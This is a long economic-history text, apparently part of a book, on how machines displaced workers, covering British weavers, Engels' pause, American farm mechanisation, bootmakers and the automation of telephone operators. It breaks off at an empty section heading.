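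The power loom can't explain the whole collapse in hand weavers' pay. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833. If each loom in 1820 matched a hand weaver's speed but ran for 50% more hours, the 14,150 looms did the work of about 21,000 weavers, or 9% of the trade. Yet by then weavers had already lost more than half of their pay. Piece rates for muslin, a light cotton cloth, began to fall around 1800, before Horrocks patented his loom. Easy entry into the trade probably caused much of the early fall, since the number of weavers rose by 30% between 1806 and 1820. After 1820 the power loom kept pay from recovering and then eliminated the work.

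Pay fell long before the number of weavers did. There were as many hand weavers in 1831 as in 1820, although they earned less than a third of what weavers had earned in 1806. The task model predicts this for workers who cannot easily move to other tasks. Some historians think weavers stayed because they valued their independence and hated factory discipline. Weavers also had few other jobs to take. Cotton factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and owners mostly hired women and children, whom they could pay less, to run the new looms. As piece rates fell, hand weavers worked longer days to make up the difference, which put still more cloth on the market.

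American weaving jobs grew for decades after the power loom arrived, but in Britain most of the people who gained factory work had not owned hand looms.

### Engels' pause

The hand weavers' losses would have mattered less to workers as a whole if wages had risen elsewhere. In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that factory owners were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) gave that name to the decades when output per worker rose but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) hardly did.

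| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

He estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the mid-nineteenth, while the profit share rose from about 20% to over 40%.

Allen attributes this to a shortage of capital. New technology needed factories, machines and housing for the workers who moved to towns, and extra labour was a poor substitute for them. He estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2. Workers saved almost nothing, so investment had to come from the income of capitalists and landowners. As profits rose, capitalists invested part of them, and by about mid-century the capital stock had caught up with the technology.

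In the task model, leaving land aside, suppose the labour share is 60% and the elasticity is 0.2. A 1% rise in workers' productivity then lowers the wage by 1% (1 − 0.4/0.2 = −1), and a 1% rise in capital per worker raises it by 2% (0.4/0.2 = 2). Wages therefore stand still if capital per worker grows half as fast as productivity, and rise if it grows faster. This can happen without machines taking over any tasks, so the pause in wages is not by itself evidence of displacement.

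Allen fitted his model to the shares of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes between those dates and the recovery of wages afterwards. That supports the explanation if the wage and output figures are right, but economic historians disagree about both.

Crafts used newer estimates of output and Allen's cost-of-living index. The table gives growth from 1780 to 1840. Crafts quotes the last two estimates but does not think their wage data are better than those Allen used.

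| Estimate | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| Allen (2009) | +46% | +12% |
| Crafts (2020) | +38% | +21% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) | | +35% |
| Clark (2010) | | +46.5% |

By Crafts's figures, real wages lagged behind output per worker in 1840 but had nearly caught up by 1850, when output per worker was 54% above its 1770 level and real wages were 49% above theirs.

Much of the difference between Allen's price index and that of the economic historian Gregory Clark comes from the price of bread. Clark inferred it from the price of wheat because he suspected that bakers had lowered the quality of their loaves. Allen used the prices customers paid and pointed out that the law defined a standard loaf. Acemoglu and Johnson find Allen's case more convincing, since Clark offers no direct evidence that quality fell. Hand weavers' real pay collapsed by either index.

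Crafts also objects to the way Allen calculated labour's share of income. Workers' living standards depended on what their wages could buy, which in this period was mostly food. But labour's share of national income depends on wages relative to the prices of everything the country produces, including cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper and which Britain largely exported. Measured that way, wages rose almost as fast as output. Crafts puts labour's share at 56% in 1800 and 59% in 1840, whereas Allen has it falling from 56% to 49%. Profits still grew from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners' rents.

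Crafts's objection is good, and it weakens the claim that machines shifted income from workers to factory owners. But it has little bearing on the living standards of families who spent about three quarters of their money on food. Wage series also measure the pay of people in work, so a household that lost its spinning income could become poorer while the average wage rose.

### The optimists' case

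Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, argue that the Industrial Revolution did not cause large-scale technological unemployment. They think people have misread the Luddite protests. The Luddites in Nottingham cared more about low wages and working practices than about machines, and those in Lancashire broke machines because they were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the Yorkshire rioters, who finished woollen cloth by hand, were clearly trying to stop mechanisation. Workers also complained about long factory hours, which would be unlikely if work had been scarce.

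Mokyr and colleagues accept that hand weavers and frame knitters, who made stockings, suffered badly, but they call the transition "by and large a one-generation affair". Machines could do only a limited range of tasks, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Inventors also created new products and new industries. A weaver's children could work in a cotton mill or become engineers or telegraph operators. Mokyr and colleagues consider the modest wages and miserable conditions in the factories to be the larger problems.

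They also point out that economists had largely stopped discussing the question by the late nineteenth century. This is weak evidence about hand spinners, because economists could have neglected them just as historians did. Humphries and Schneider, in an article for the British Academy, explain that historians neglected hand spinners partly because almost all of them were women and children who worked at home with simple equipment.

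### Facts and time horizons

Some of this disagreement is about facts. Schneider says that many women could not find enough work for decades, while Mokyr and colleagues say that large-scale unemployment did not occur. Acemoglu and Johnson, though otherwise pessimistic about the period, also write that there was no mass unemployment. Schneider has the better evidence on hand spinning because he looked for women's work place by place, whereas the displaced workers in the optimists' account are chiefly weavers and knitters. The surviving records may not be good enough to establish how many former spinners found other jobs, how quickly real wages rose or whether labour's share fell.

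Other disagreements are about how long a loss can last and still count as temporary. In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book conceding that it could seriously harm workers. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the weavers' distress helped change his mind. This is compatible with the point Mokyr and colleagues stress, that he still expected higher productivity to raise the demand for labour in the long run.

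Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, also accept that the economy has created more jobs than it has lost over the past two hundred years, but stress that the transitions were painful for some workers. Mokyr and colleagues acknowledge that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the new productivity. A woman who was 20 when spinning work disappeared from her village in 1790 would have been 64 when the parishes answered the commission.

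## From farm to factory to office in the United States

Hand spinning disappeared from British villages within two generations, and little replaced it. American farming employed far more people and took about 150 years to decline, so other industries had time to grow. According to Olmstead's chapter *Agriculture* in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, a farmer in 1820 with a walking plough, a sickle and a flail needed 50 to 60 hours to grow an acre of wheat. Horse-drawn machines had cut this to 8 to 10 hours by 1890, and tractors and combine harvesters had cut it to 3 or 4 by 1930.

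### How farming's share fell

The table gives two estimates of farming's share of American workers. The official estimate comes from *Farm Labor, Use of Fertilizer, Farm Expenditures, and Cash Rent*, a chapter of the US Census Bureau's 1959 Census of Agriculture, except for the 2000 figure, which is Olmstead's. The other columns come from Lebergott's *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960* (1966).

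| Year | Farming (official) | Farming (Lebergott) | Manufacturing (Lebergott) | Trade (Lebergott) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 64% | 55% | 15% | 6% |
| 1880 | 49% | 51% | 19% | 11% |
| 1910 | 31% | 31% | 22% | 14% |
| 1920 | 27% | 26% | 27% | 14% |
| 1950 | 12% | 12% | 24% | 19% |
| 1959–60 | 6% | 8% | 23% | 19% |
| 2000 | 2.4% | | | |

The estimates for 1850 differ because Lebergott counts fewer farm workers in a larger workforce. Estimates for later years differ partly because farm work is seasonal. In 1959, the number of people working on farms ranged from 4.7 million in February to 7.2 million in June.

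Farming's share of employment fell for sixty years before the number of farm workers did. By the official count, that number rose from 4.9 million in 1850 to 11.6 million in 1910, but other work grew faster. Farm employment rose even though machines saved a great deal of labour on each acre, because settlers were opening up new land and the population was growing fast. Large numbers of people began leaving farms only after 1940, and more than 15 million left between 1945 and 1960.

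Factories were the main destination only for a time. In Lebergott's figures, farming's share of workers fell 23 percentage points between 1910 and 1960, while manufacturing's rose only one point and trade's rose five. Most of the other gains were in services and government.

### Push and pull

Farm workers can leave because machines make them unnecessary or because other jobs pay better. Economists call these labour push and labour pull. Both reduce farming's share of workers and raise wages, so neither trend shows which was at work. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2009), in *Structural Change out of Agriculture*, separate them by looking at prices.

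Suppose a worker produces A units of food on a farm or M units of other goods elsewhere. If output in each sector is proportional to the number of workers, their model gives

farming's share of workers = (α + γ/A + αµ/M) / (1 + α)

Here α is the weight people give to food, γ is the food they need to survive, and µ is what households make or do for themselves, such as washing clothes by hand. When A rises, it takes fewer farmers to feed everyone, and people spend little of their extra income on food. When M rises, factory wages go up, and people buy more of what they used to make or do for themselves.

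When α is 0.25, γ/A is 0.25 and µ/M is 1, 60% of workers start in farming. Doubling output per worker in farming has the same effect on jobs as doubling it in the other sector, but the opposite effect on prices.

| What doubles | Farming's share of workers | Price of other goods relative to food |
|---|---|---|
| Output per farm worker | 60% to 50% | Doubles |
| Output per worker elsewhere | 60% to 50% | Halves |

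In the United States, manufactured goods became steadily cheaper relative to food until 1918, which suggests that rising productivity in manufacturing pulled workers off farms. After the Second World War they became more expensive relative to food, which suggests that rising farm productivity pushed workers out. Productivity estimates show the same reversal. From 1820 to 1948 productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster outside farming than in it, but from 1948 to 2002 it grew by 1.7% a year on farms and 1.4% elsewhere. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2011) found a similar pattern across 12 industrialised countries, with pull dominating until 1920 and push after 1960.

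The test works less well for a country that exports food, because better farming can draw workers into agriculture there. The study gives this little weight, since the United States exported less than 10% of its grain in the late nineteenth century. But American farm employment rose by half between 1860 and 1880, and Lebergott links that growth to American wheat sales in Europe.

Push and pull are also connected. Higher factory wages made hired hands expensive and gave farmers a reason to buy machines, much as rising wages led to the adoption of the power loom in Ulster. Some of the mechanization that pushed workers off farms after 1945 may therefore have been a response to the pull of factory wages.

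### Why moving off the land helped workers

As farmers bought reapers and better ploughs, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% in 1850 to 17% in 1910, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo, who used estimates from Budd's *Factor Shares, 1850-1910* (1960). In industry, labour's share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Activity moved from farming to industry, which paid more of its income to workers, and this composition effect helped labour demand to grow while machines were displacing farm workers.

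A simplified example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose farming and industry each produce half of all output in 1850, and farming's share falls to 30% by 1910. These output shares are invented, but the labour shares are the estimates above, with industry's share staying at its 1890 level.

| | Labour's share of all income |
|---|---|
| 1850 | 40% |
| 1910, if farming had still produced half of output | 36% |
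| 1910, with farming at 30% of output | 44% |

Labour's share rose by almost four percentage points, but it would have fallen by four without the shift. The farm percentages are less reliable than the industrial ones because most farm workers were family members who drew no wage, so economists have to decide how much of a farmer's income is pay for work and how much is a return on land.

The size of the composition effect depends on how much activity moves and on the gap between the two labour shares. In the example, 20 points of output move to a sector whose labour share is 38 points higher, which adds 7.6 points to labour's share overall. If the gap were two points, the same move would add only 0.4. After 1987 activity moved from manufacturing to services, where the labour share was similar. Acemoglu and Restrepo accordingly find that shifts between industries did little to offset the displacement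 they measure in that period.

### What tractors did

The first tractors were too big and clumsy for most farms. Ford began mass-producing a small one in 1917, and International Harvester's Farmall, introduced in 1924, could cultivate between rows of growing crops. Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) estimated how much labour tractors had replaced by 1960.

For the years up to 1944, they used a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimate that tractors saved 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of caring for horses and mules a year. For 1944 to 1959, they calculated how many more hours the 1959 crops would have taken at 1944 labour per acre. They credited tractors with three quarters of the saving before harvest and none of the saving at harvest, then added the further saving on animal care. The savings from the two periods total 3.44 billion hours a year,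 equal to 1.72 million workers at 2,000 hours each, or 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

With more generous assumptions about the second period, the figure rises to about 35%. Either way, most of the decline had other causes, such as combines, cotton pickers, fertiliser and better seed. Olmstead and Rhode also estimate that without tractors the country would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960.

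Tractors could hurt farmers who never bought one. The land used to grow feed for American horses and mules fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. Most of the freed land went into producing food and fibre for people, which Olmstead and Rhode think almost surely lowered farm prices. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so lower prices meant lower incomes for many farmers.

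### Who left the farms

*Have Robots Taken All of Our Jobs Before* (2019) compares places where the usual crops suited tractors with places where they did not. For every farm resident in 1910 whose work tractors could affect, 0.4 people had left farms by 1930 and 0.5 by 1940. Manufacturing gained 0.2 jobs for each such resident over the same period.

The 0.2 jobs for every 0.5 people are roughly what the movers would have needed, because farm residents include children and others who did not work for pay, and about 40% of Americans were in the workforce in 1930. The estimates do not show that the same people got the jobs, and other evidence suggests that many did not. French, in a dissertation on labour markets, finds that mechanisation in the early twentieth century pushed farm labourers out of their occupation, raised income inequality and affected the prospects of their children.

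During the Depression, between 1931 and 1933, about 750,000 more people moved to farms than left them. Boone and Wilse-Samson, in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, find that most went to farms with little machinery. Mechanised farms were shedding workers at the same time, and many of those workers turned to subsistence farming. Displaced workers could move into more productive jobs only when other industries were hiring.

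Some of the decline happened without anyone changing occupation, because farmers retired and their children did other work. If farm workers' ages were spread evenly over a 40-year working life, a quarter of them would retire every decade. The official count of farm workers fell by 9% in the 1920s, 13% in the 1930s and 22% in the 1940s, so retirement without replacement could have accounted for the whole decline in each decade. In the 1950s the count fell by 40%, and retirement could have accounted for at most about 60% of that. Lebergott's count fell by only 24% in the 1950s, and retirement could have accounted for all of it.

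These are upper limits because some farm children did become farmers, and for each one who did, one more older worker must have left to produce the same total decline. The later figures are still consistent with a large role for family decisions. According to USDA figures that Quartz (2026) quotes, the number of farm owners and family members working on farms fell from 7.6 million in 1950 to 2.06 million in 2000, a drop of 73%, compared with 51% for hired workers.

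### Black sharecroppers

Sharecroppers farmed a plot of somebody else's land and gave the owner part of the crop, often half. Many were Black families growing cotton in the South. They usually lived on the land, so a family that lost its plot also lost its home.

Cotton was slow to mechanise because tractors could plough the fields but not pick the cotton. John Rust patented the first successful spindle cotton picker in 1928, but machines picked almost none of the crop until after the Second World War. By 1968 they picked 96% of it. Before mechanical picking spread, landlords with tractors needed fewer families year-round and could hire day labourers for the harvest. From 1933 the federal government also paid landowners to plant less cotton, and many of them evicted sharecroppers.

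About six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970. The migration began during the First World War, when northern factories were short of workers, so the mechanical cotton picker, which came later, cannot have started it. People first left for northern jobs and to escape segregation. As workers left, landlords had more reason to buy machines, and the families who had stayed then lost work to those machines. The dates alone don't show how much each cause contributed after 1945.

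### Making the same thing by hand and by machine

Factories could hire people from farms partly because factory jobs often needed less skill than the craft work they replaced. The best evidence comes from *Hand and Machine Labor*, a comparison of hand and machine production that Congress ordered in 1894 and the Department of Labor published in 1899. Federal agents listed every operation in making a specific product, such as 50 dozen four-inch triangular saw files, both in a modern factory and in a workshop using old hand methods. They then matched the operations that did the same job.

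Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023), in *De-skilling*, digitised records for 626 manufactured products. On average, a matched operation took 17% as much time with machine methods as by hand. Only a quarter to a third of that advantage came from steam or water power, and about half the operations in the modern factories used neither. Much of the rest came from dividing the work more finely among workers.

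The records also show that new tasks came with the machines that removed old ones. In the products studied, 329 hand operations had no counterpart in the factory, while 3,275 factory operations had no counterpart in hand production. Many of the new operations involved running the steam power. These counts don't show whether the new operations employed as many people as the old ones.

To measure skill, Atack and colleagues sorted job titles into skilled workers, semi-skilled operatives, labourers and a few office jobs. They then checked who did each of 4,405 matched sets of operations. Operatives and labourers did a larger share of the work in factory production than in hand production in 36% of the sets, and a smaller share in fewer than 3%.

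Power explains little of this loss of skill. Power-driven operations lost skill more often than others making the same product, but the difference accounts for only 7% of the total loss. However, factory owners chose which operations to power, so this comparison could be misleading. To avoid this problem, a historian of technology on the team looked only at the verbs describing the operations and judged whether nineteenth-century machines could do them. The historian judged that machines could do "cutting" and "sewing", for example, but not "overseeing" or "finishing". Using those judgements to isolate the effect of power raises the estimate to 15%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 26%.

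The division of labour matters much more. Each factory worker did a much smaller fraction of a product's operations than a hand worker did, which accounts for about 40% of the loss of skill. In Autor and Thompson's terms, people who could not do an artisan's hardest task could not do the job at all. Once a factory split the job up, untrained workers could do the easier parts. This hurt artisans but opened the work to people arriving from farms.

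The study exaggerates the typical change because its agents looked for the most modern factories and the most old-fashioned workshops, most of the hand records described earlier decades, and the products were not a representative sample. The records are still unusually good evidence of how tasks changed, because they compare the same operation in workshops and factories, so researchers do not have to infer tasks from job titles.

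### The growth of office work

*Hand and Machine Labor* dealt almost entirely with the shop floor, so it missed much of the work that factories added. Atack and colleagues cite census research by Katz and Margo showing that skilled manual workers' share of manufacturing jobs fell by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910. Operatives and labourers gained seven of those points and white-collar workers gained the other ten. Katz and Margo attribute the white-collar gain to the growth of firms. An artisan could keep track of a small shop himself, but a large factory needed people to schedule work, pay wages, order materials and keep records.

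Growing railways, banks, insurers and shops needed clerks too. Clerical workers rose from about 3% of American workers in 1900 to 12% in 1950, according to the census. Acemoglu and Restrepo list clerical work, alongside factory jobs, among the new occupations that kept up labour demand while farms were mechanising. Typewriters and adding machines saved time on each letter and sum, but businesses wanted so many more letters and sums that they kept hiring.

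Office jobs also required academic and clerical skills that farm and factory jobs mostly did not. A clerk had to spell, write clearly, do arithmetic and follow written instructions, and many jobs required typing, shorthand or bookkeeping. Even for switchboard work, telephone companies wanted young women with some schooling.

For most of the nineteenth century, few workers had much education. Lebergott estimates that between 1800 and 1870 the average worker had attended school for less than two months a year while in school, and that the figure cannot have risen much above three months before 1900. He concludes that formal education did little for American growth in that period. This is plausible for an economy of farms and workshops, but it does not apply to the office economy that followed.

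As high schools spread, the share of young Americans who graduated rose from less than one in ten in 1910 to about half by 1940. A farmer's daughter who could type could take jobs that her father could not, which helps explain why so much of the movement out of farming took place between generations. A lack of schooling also kept people from making this move. Lebergott notes that in 1870 most southern states had only recently set up public schools and most Black workers had never attended one. Their grandchildren went to segregated schools with shorter terms and less money, and few employers would hire those who qualified for office work.

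## Who moves: people already in the trade and people who never join it

American farming may have lost many of its workers because older farmers retired and their children took other jobs, without farmers themselves changing occupation. An occupation can shrink because employers dismiss people, because people retire, or because fewer young people join, and different people bear the burden in each case.

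Suppose a trade employs 1,000 people, and 100 of them leave each year to retire, marry or change jobs. The number of jobs a year later determines how many newcomers employers hire and how many workers they dismiss.

| Jobs a year later | Newcomers hired | Workers dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 950 | 50 | 0 |
| 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 0 | 100 |

If the trade loses 50 jobs, nobody already in it has to leave, but 50 young people who would have joined must find something else. These young people lose only the difference between this job and their next best choice, which may be small. If the trade loses 200 jobs, 100 people lose work they may have done for decades, along with whatever extra pay their experience earned them.

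The speed of the decline therefore matters as much as its size. If careers last 40 years, as in the farming example, employment can fall by about 2.5% a year through retirement alone.

### English bootmakers

In 1851 about 220,000 people in England made boots and shoes, roughly one worker in thirty, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. A craftsman might know the whole trade, from cutting the leather to finishing the boot. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather, and workers using it could produce more than four times as much as those working by hand. Thousands of bootmakers in at least one district struck for more than a year to keep the machines out.

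Published census figures don't show most of what followed, because officials sorted everyone into about 800 industry-level categories. A woman who sewed by hand and a woman who ran a sewing machine both counted as bootmakers. The original answers were more specific, and in *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, Vipond (2022) used them to build about 15,000 categories by reducing each answer to a task. "Boot and shoe binder", for example, became "binder", the person who stitched the upper part of the boot by hand.

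According to the abstract of her later paper on the bootmakers, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared between 1851 and 1911. Machinists, riveters and operators replaced binders and cordwainers (the old name for shoemakers), and larger firms also needed foremen, clerks and wholesalers. The net loss of 8,000 jobs fits the industry totals, which fell from about 220,000 to about 213,000.

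Vipond finds that the change rarely displaced existing bootmakers. Instead, young men stopped entering the artisan trade. If the 152,000 jobs came out of the original 220,000, artisan employment fell by about 2% a year on average. Retirement alone could have reduced it by 2.5% a year, so the finding is plausible.

The binders are the hardest case for this account. *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2020), an earlier summary, reports that nearly every English county lost 90% of its binders after the sewing machine arrived. Its preliminary estimate is that about 30,000 women bootmakers suffered technological unemployment and 110,000 men were displaced. The later finding replaces these figures for bootmakers in general, but the explanation in its abstract concerns young men, so it is less clear that women who bound shoes at home in the 1850s had as gentle a transition.

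The new jobs were also in different places from the old ones. Artisans had worked all over England, but nearly half of the new jobs were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, so in the rest of the country close to two artisan jobs disappeared for each new one. A binder in Devon who wanted to become a sewing machinist would probably have had to move.

Even where employment in an industry held steady, the next generation had less chance of joining the trade than the people already in it had had. England's population roughly doubled between 1851 and 1911, so if an industry employed about the same number of people in both years, a young person's chance of a job there fell by about half. The census categories show that young men stayed out of the craft, but not whether they earned more or less elsewhere.

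### The night the exchange went dial

Telephone operators are a better test of what happens to both groups, because researchers know when the machine arrived in each city. In the early twentieth century an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. By 1920 operators made up about 4% of young, white, American-born working women, and many other young women held the job for a time. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which dominated the industry, wanted operators with good eyesight and hearing, legible handwriting, quick arithmetic and patience with rude customers. It did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

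Dial telephones let customers connect their own local calls. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses to machinery at the exchange, which found the right line. Engineers spent two or three years preparing for the change, but the cutover, when they cut the wires to the switchboard and connected the machines, took a few minutes. Operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

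Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated the cutovers from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. They concentrated on 2,846 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually changed over at once. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940. They then compared how the work of young women changed in cities that switched with how it changed in cities that did not, using this equation:

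Y = β × D + city effect + year effect + population controls + error

Y is an outcome, such as the percentage of young women who worked as operators. D is 1 if the city had switched to dial and 0 if it had not. The city effect removes lasting differences between cities, and the year effect removes changes they all share, such as the spread of high schools. Feigenbaum and Gross estimated both effects separately for each age. β is the effect of the cutover.

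The comparison would mislead if AT&T had chosen cities where young women's job prospects were already changing. It did choose larger cities first, so the equation includes population, but the timing was otherwise partly haphazard. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Beforehand, employment, marriage and schooling had followed similar paths in cities that switched and cities that did not, so a causal reading is reasonable.

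### Young women who never became operators

After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators in the city fell immediately and permanently by 50–80%. This removed nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women there. Because turnover among operators reached 40% a year, far more than 2% of young women would have held one of these jobs at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the change may have closed off a first job for 10–15% of the women in the generations most affected.

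Yet young women's employment rate did not fall. The table shows, for each age group, how the share of working women in each type of job changed after a cutover, in percentage points.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 | +0.11 |

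Women in their early twenties mostly went into office jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work. Teenagers more often waited tables, which paid less. The typical pay of the occupations held by 16- to 20-year-olds fell by about 2%, while for 21- to 25-year-olds it hardly changed.

The evidence that no jobs were lost overall is weaker than the evidence that operators' jobs disappeared. The estimated effect on the share of young women in work is +0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error from about −0.8 to +0.9. The share of all young women who worked as operators fell by 0.66 points, so the data can't quite rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced. The growth in typing and restaurant work makes that unlikely, because those jobs would probably not have grown in just those cities and years if nothing had offset the loss.

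### Why other employers hired them

In the task model, cheaper production can offset the displacement of workers. Dial telephones did little to make production cheaper in the rest of the economy. Telephone companies often raised their rates after switching to dial, citing the new equipment to justify the increase to regulators, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. The telephone industry did not find other jobs for young women either, since the technicians who maintained the new machinery were nearly all men.

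Feigenbaum and Gross also considered whether young women had accepted lower pay or pushed other people out of work. They found no sign that women's wages fell in cities that switched, but the census first recorded wages in 1940, and the estimates are too rough to rule out a change of 10% in either direction. Young white women's share of typing and restaurant jobs did not rise, so they do not seem to have taken these jobs from Black women or anyone else.

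The remaining explanation is new demand for the workers whom the telephone companies no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For instance, a doctor who wanted a stenographer to take notes on patients no longer had to compete with the telephone company to hire young women. "Medical stenographer" became a job title in these years. An earlier version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), also found that after a cutover, newspapers carried more job advertisements for the occupations that absorbed young women.

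In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, automation makes some workers easier to hire, which gives employers a reason to invent tasks for them. The study's evidence fits this theory, but its data cover combinations of occupation and industry, not tasks, and the pattern appeared only for secretarial work. Restaurants may have hired more people to do what waitresses had always done.

Other employers did not always hire the young women who might otherwise have become operators. Young women's employment fell after a cutover in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, and in cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. Clerical work was expanding across the country, which helped the women who could not get operator jobs in the 1920s. The spinners who lost their work in English villages more than a century earlier had no comparable industry nearby.

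### Operators ten years later

To find out what happened to women who already worked as operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow individuals from one census to the next. This was difficult because most women changed their surname when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a public family-tree website where users attach census and marriage records to their ancestors. They followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940.

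The study compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood. It then checked whether the gap between operators and their neighbours changed differently in cities that switched to dial. The table gives the effect of the switch after ten years, in percentage points.

| Age at the start | Still an operator in the telephone industry | Working at all | In a lower-paying occupation, if working |
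|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5 | −3 | +6 |
| 21–25 | −8 | −3 | +19 |
| 26 and over | −12 | −8 | +6 |

About three in five of the women in the comparison were no longer working ten years later, so the table shows only the difference a cutover made. A cutover reduced the chance of working most for women over 25. It had little effect on whether women in their early twenties worked, but those who did were much more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. The drop in employment among the younger groups is too small to distinguish from zero, as is the older group's shift into lower-paying work. Across all ages, women who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5% less than those they would otherwise have reached.

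Up to 40% of operators left the job every year. At that rate, if all of them had been equally likely to leave, fewer than one in a hundred would have remained after ten years. In cities that did not switch, about a quarter remained. Most of the turnover must have come from women who stayed briefly, while a smaller group made the job a career. These career operators bore much of the loss when cities switched.

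The measure of pay assigns each woman the typical 1940 earnings of women in her occupation, so it misses any pay cut within an occupation. Two censuses ten years apart also miss time out of work in between. A government survey of 78 displaced operators, published in 1933, gives more detail. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices and factories or on private switchboards. Many of those with new jobs had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

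The family trees may also leave out some of the women who lost the most. People usually add their own ancestors, so a career operator who never had children is less likely to appear. Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women the trees under-represent, which should correct much of the bias.

National figures show how the two groups' experiences are related. The table splits operators in the telephone industry into white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 and everyone else.

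| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, white, American-born women | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |
| Everyone else, mostly older women | 42,000 | 74,000 | 110,000 |
| All operators | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |

The entire fall in the number of operators in the 1930s came from fewer young women entering the occupation. The work that remained after a cutover suited experienced operators, and the Depression gave people who had jobs a reason to keep them. Longer schooling also kept some teenagers out of the workforce. The national total fell by only 16%, even though the occupation had almost closed to newcomers.

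### Ninety years to replace a switchboard

Inventors had a working idea for automatic switching in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. AT&T had plenty of money, skilled engineers and its own equipment factory, so the usual reasons for slow adoption do not apply. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) gives a two-part explanation.

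Almost everything else AT&T did depended on how operators connected calls. The company had built its equipment, prices, billing, accounts and customer service around the switchboard. Before it could automate an exchange, it had to get regulators' approval, supply customers with new telephones, and draw up new numbers and directories. The basic task model leaves out such connections. For example, a machine might save a firm $100,000 a year on one task but require it to spend $30,000 a year adapting each of four other tasks that depend on it. The firm would lose $20,000 a year by automating, even though the machine is much cheaper than the workers it replaces.

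This also explains why a narrow, repetitive task can be harder to automate than it looks. A barcode scanner saved a shop little until the shop also had inventory software, trained staff, and suppliers who printed barcodes on their packaging. Washing machines, by contrast, could replace hand laundering without other changes in the household.

The other part of the explanation concerns the size of the exchange. A network with N subscribers has N(N−1)/2 possible connections.

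| Subscribers | Possible connections |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 |
| 10,000 | About 50 million |
| 100,000 | About 5 billion |

A few operators could manage every connection in a small town, but a call in a large city might pass through several operators, so the cost of each call rose as the network grew. Automatic switching stopped this increase, which made it valuable in big cities but nearly worthless in small towns. In 1917, AT&T's engineers recommended it only for large cities with several exchanges. It spread to smaller places as the equipment improved and the towns grew. The share of the company's telephones on dial reached 32% by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

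The Depression and a wartime copper shortage also delayed the change, but only for a few years. Feigenbaum and Gross think that regulation, if anything, encouraged AT&T to invest, because the company could use new equipment to ask for higher prices, though a regulated monopoly might be expected to have less interest in cutting costs. Because the evidence comes from a single company, we can't tell how many years each obstacle added. The growth of the network explains the order in which cities switched better than it explains why AT&T took thirty years to begin.

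Slow adoption helped telephone operators less than it helped bootmakers. Boot manufacturers replaced craftsmen gradually, so an older man could often keep his customers until he retired. AT&T took almost sixty years to convert its exchanges across the country, but it converted each one in a single night. Once a city had switched, the slow national pace helped its operators only if they could move to an exchange that still needed them. Some did, and linked census records show that displaced operators, especially older ones, were more likely to move away.

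Slow national adoption spread the job losses over time. Cities that had not yet automated their exchanges kept hiring operators, and in cities that had, displaced operators could look for work with employers whose business did not depend on the telephone. If AT&T had automated every exchange in 1932, all its former operators would have been looking for work at the bottom of the Depression.

### Earnings losses in modern data

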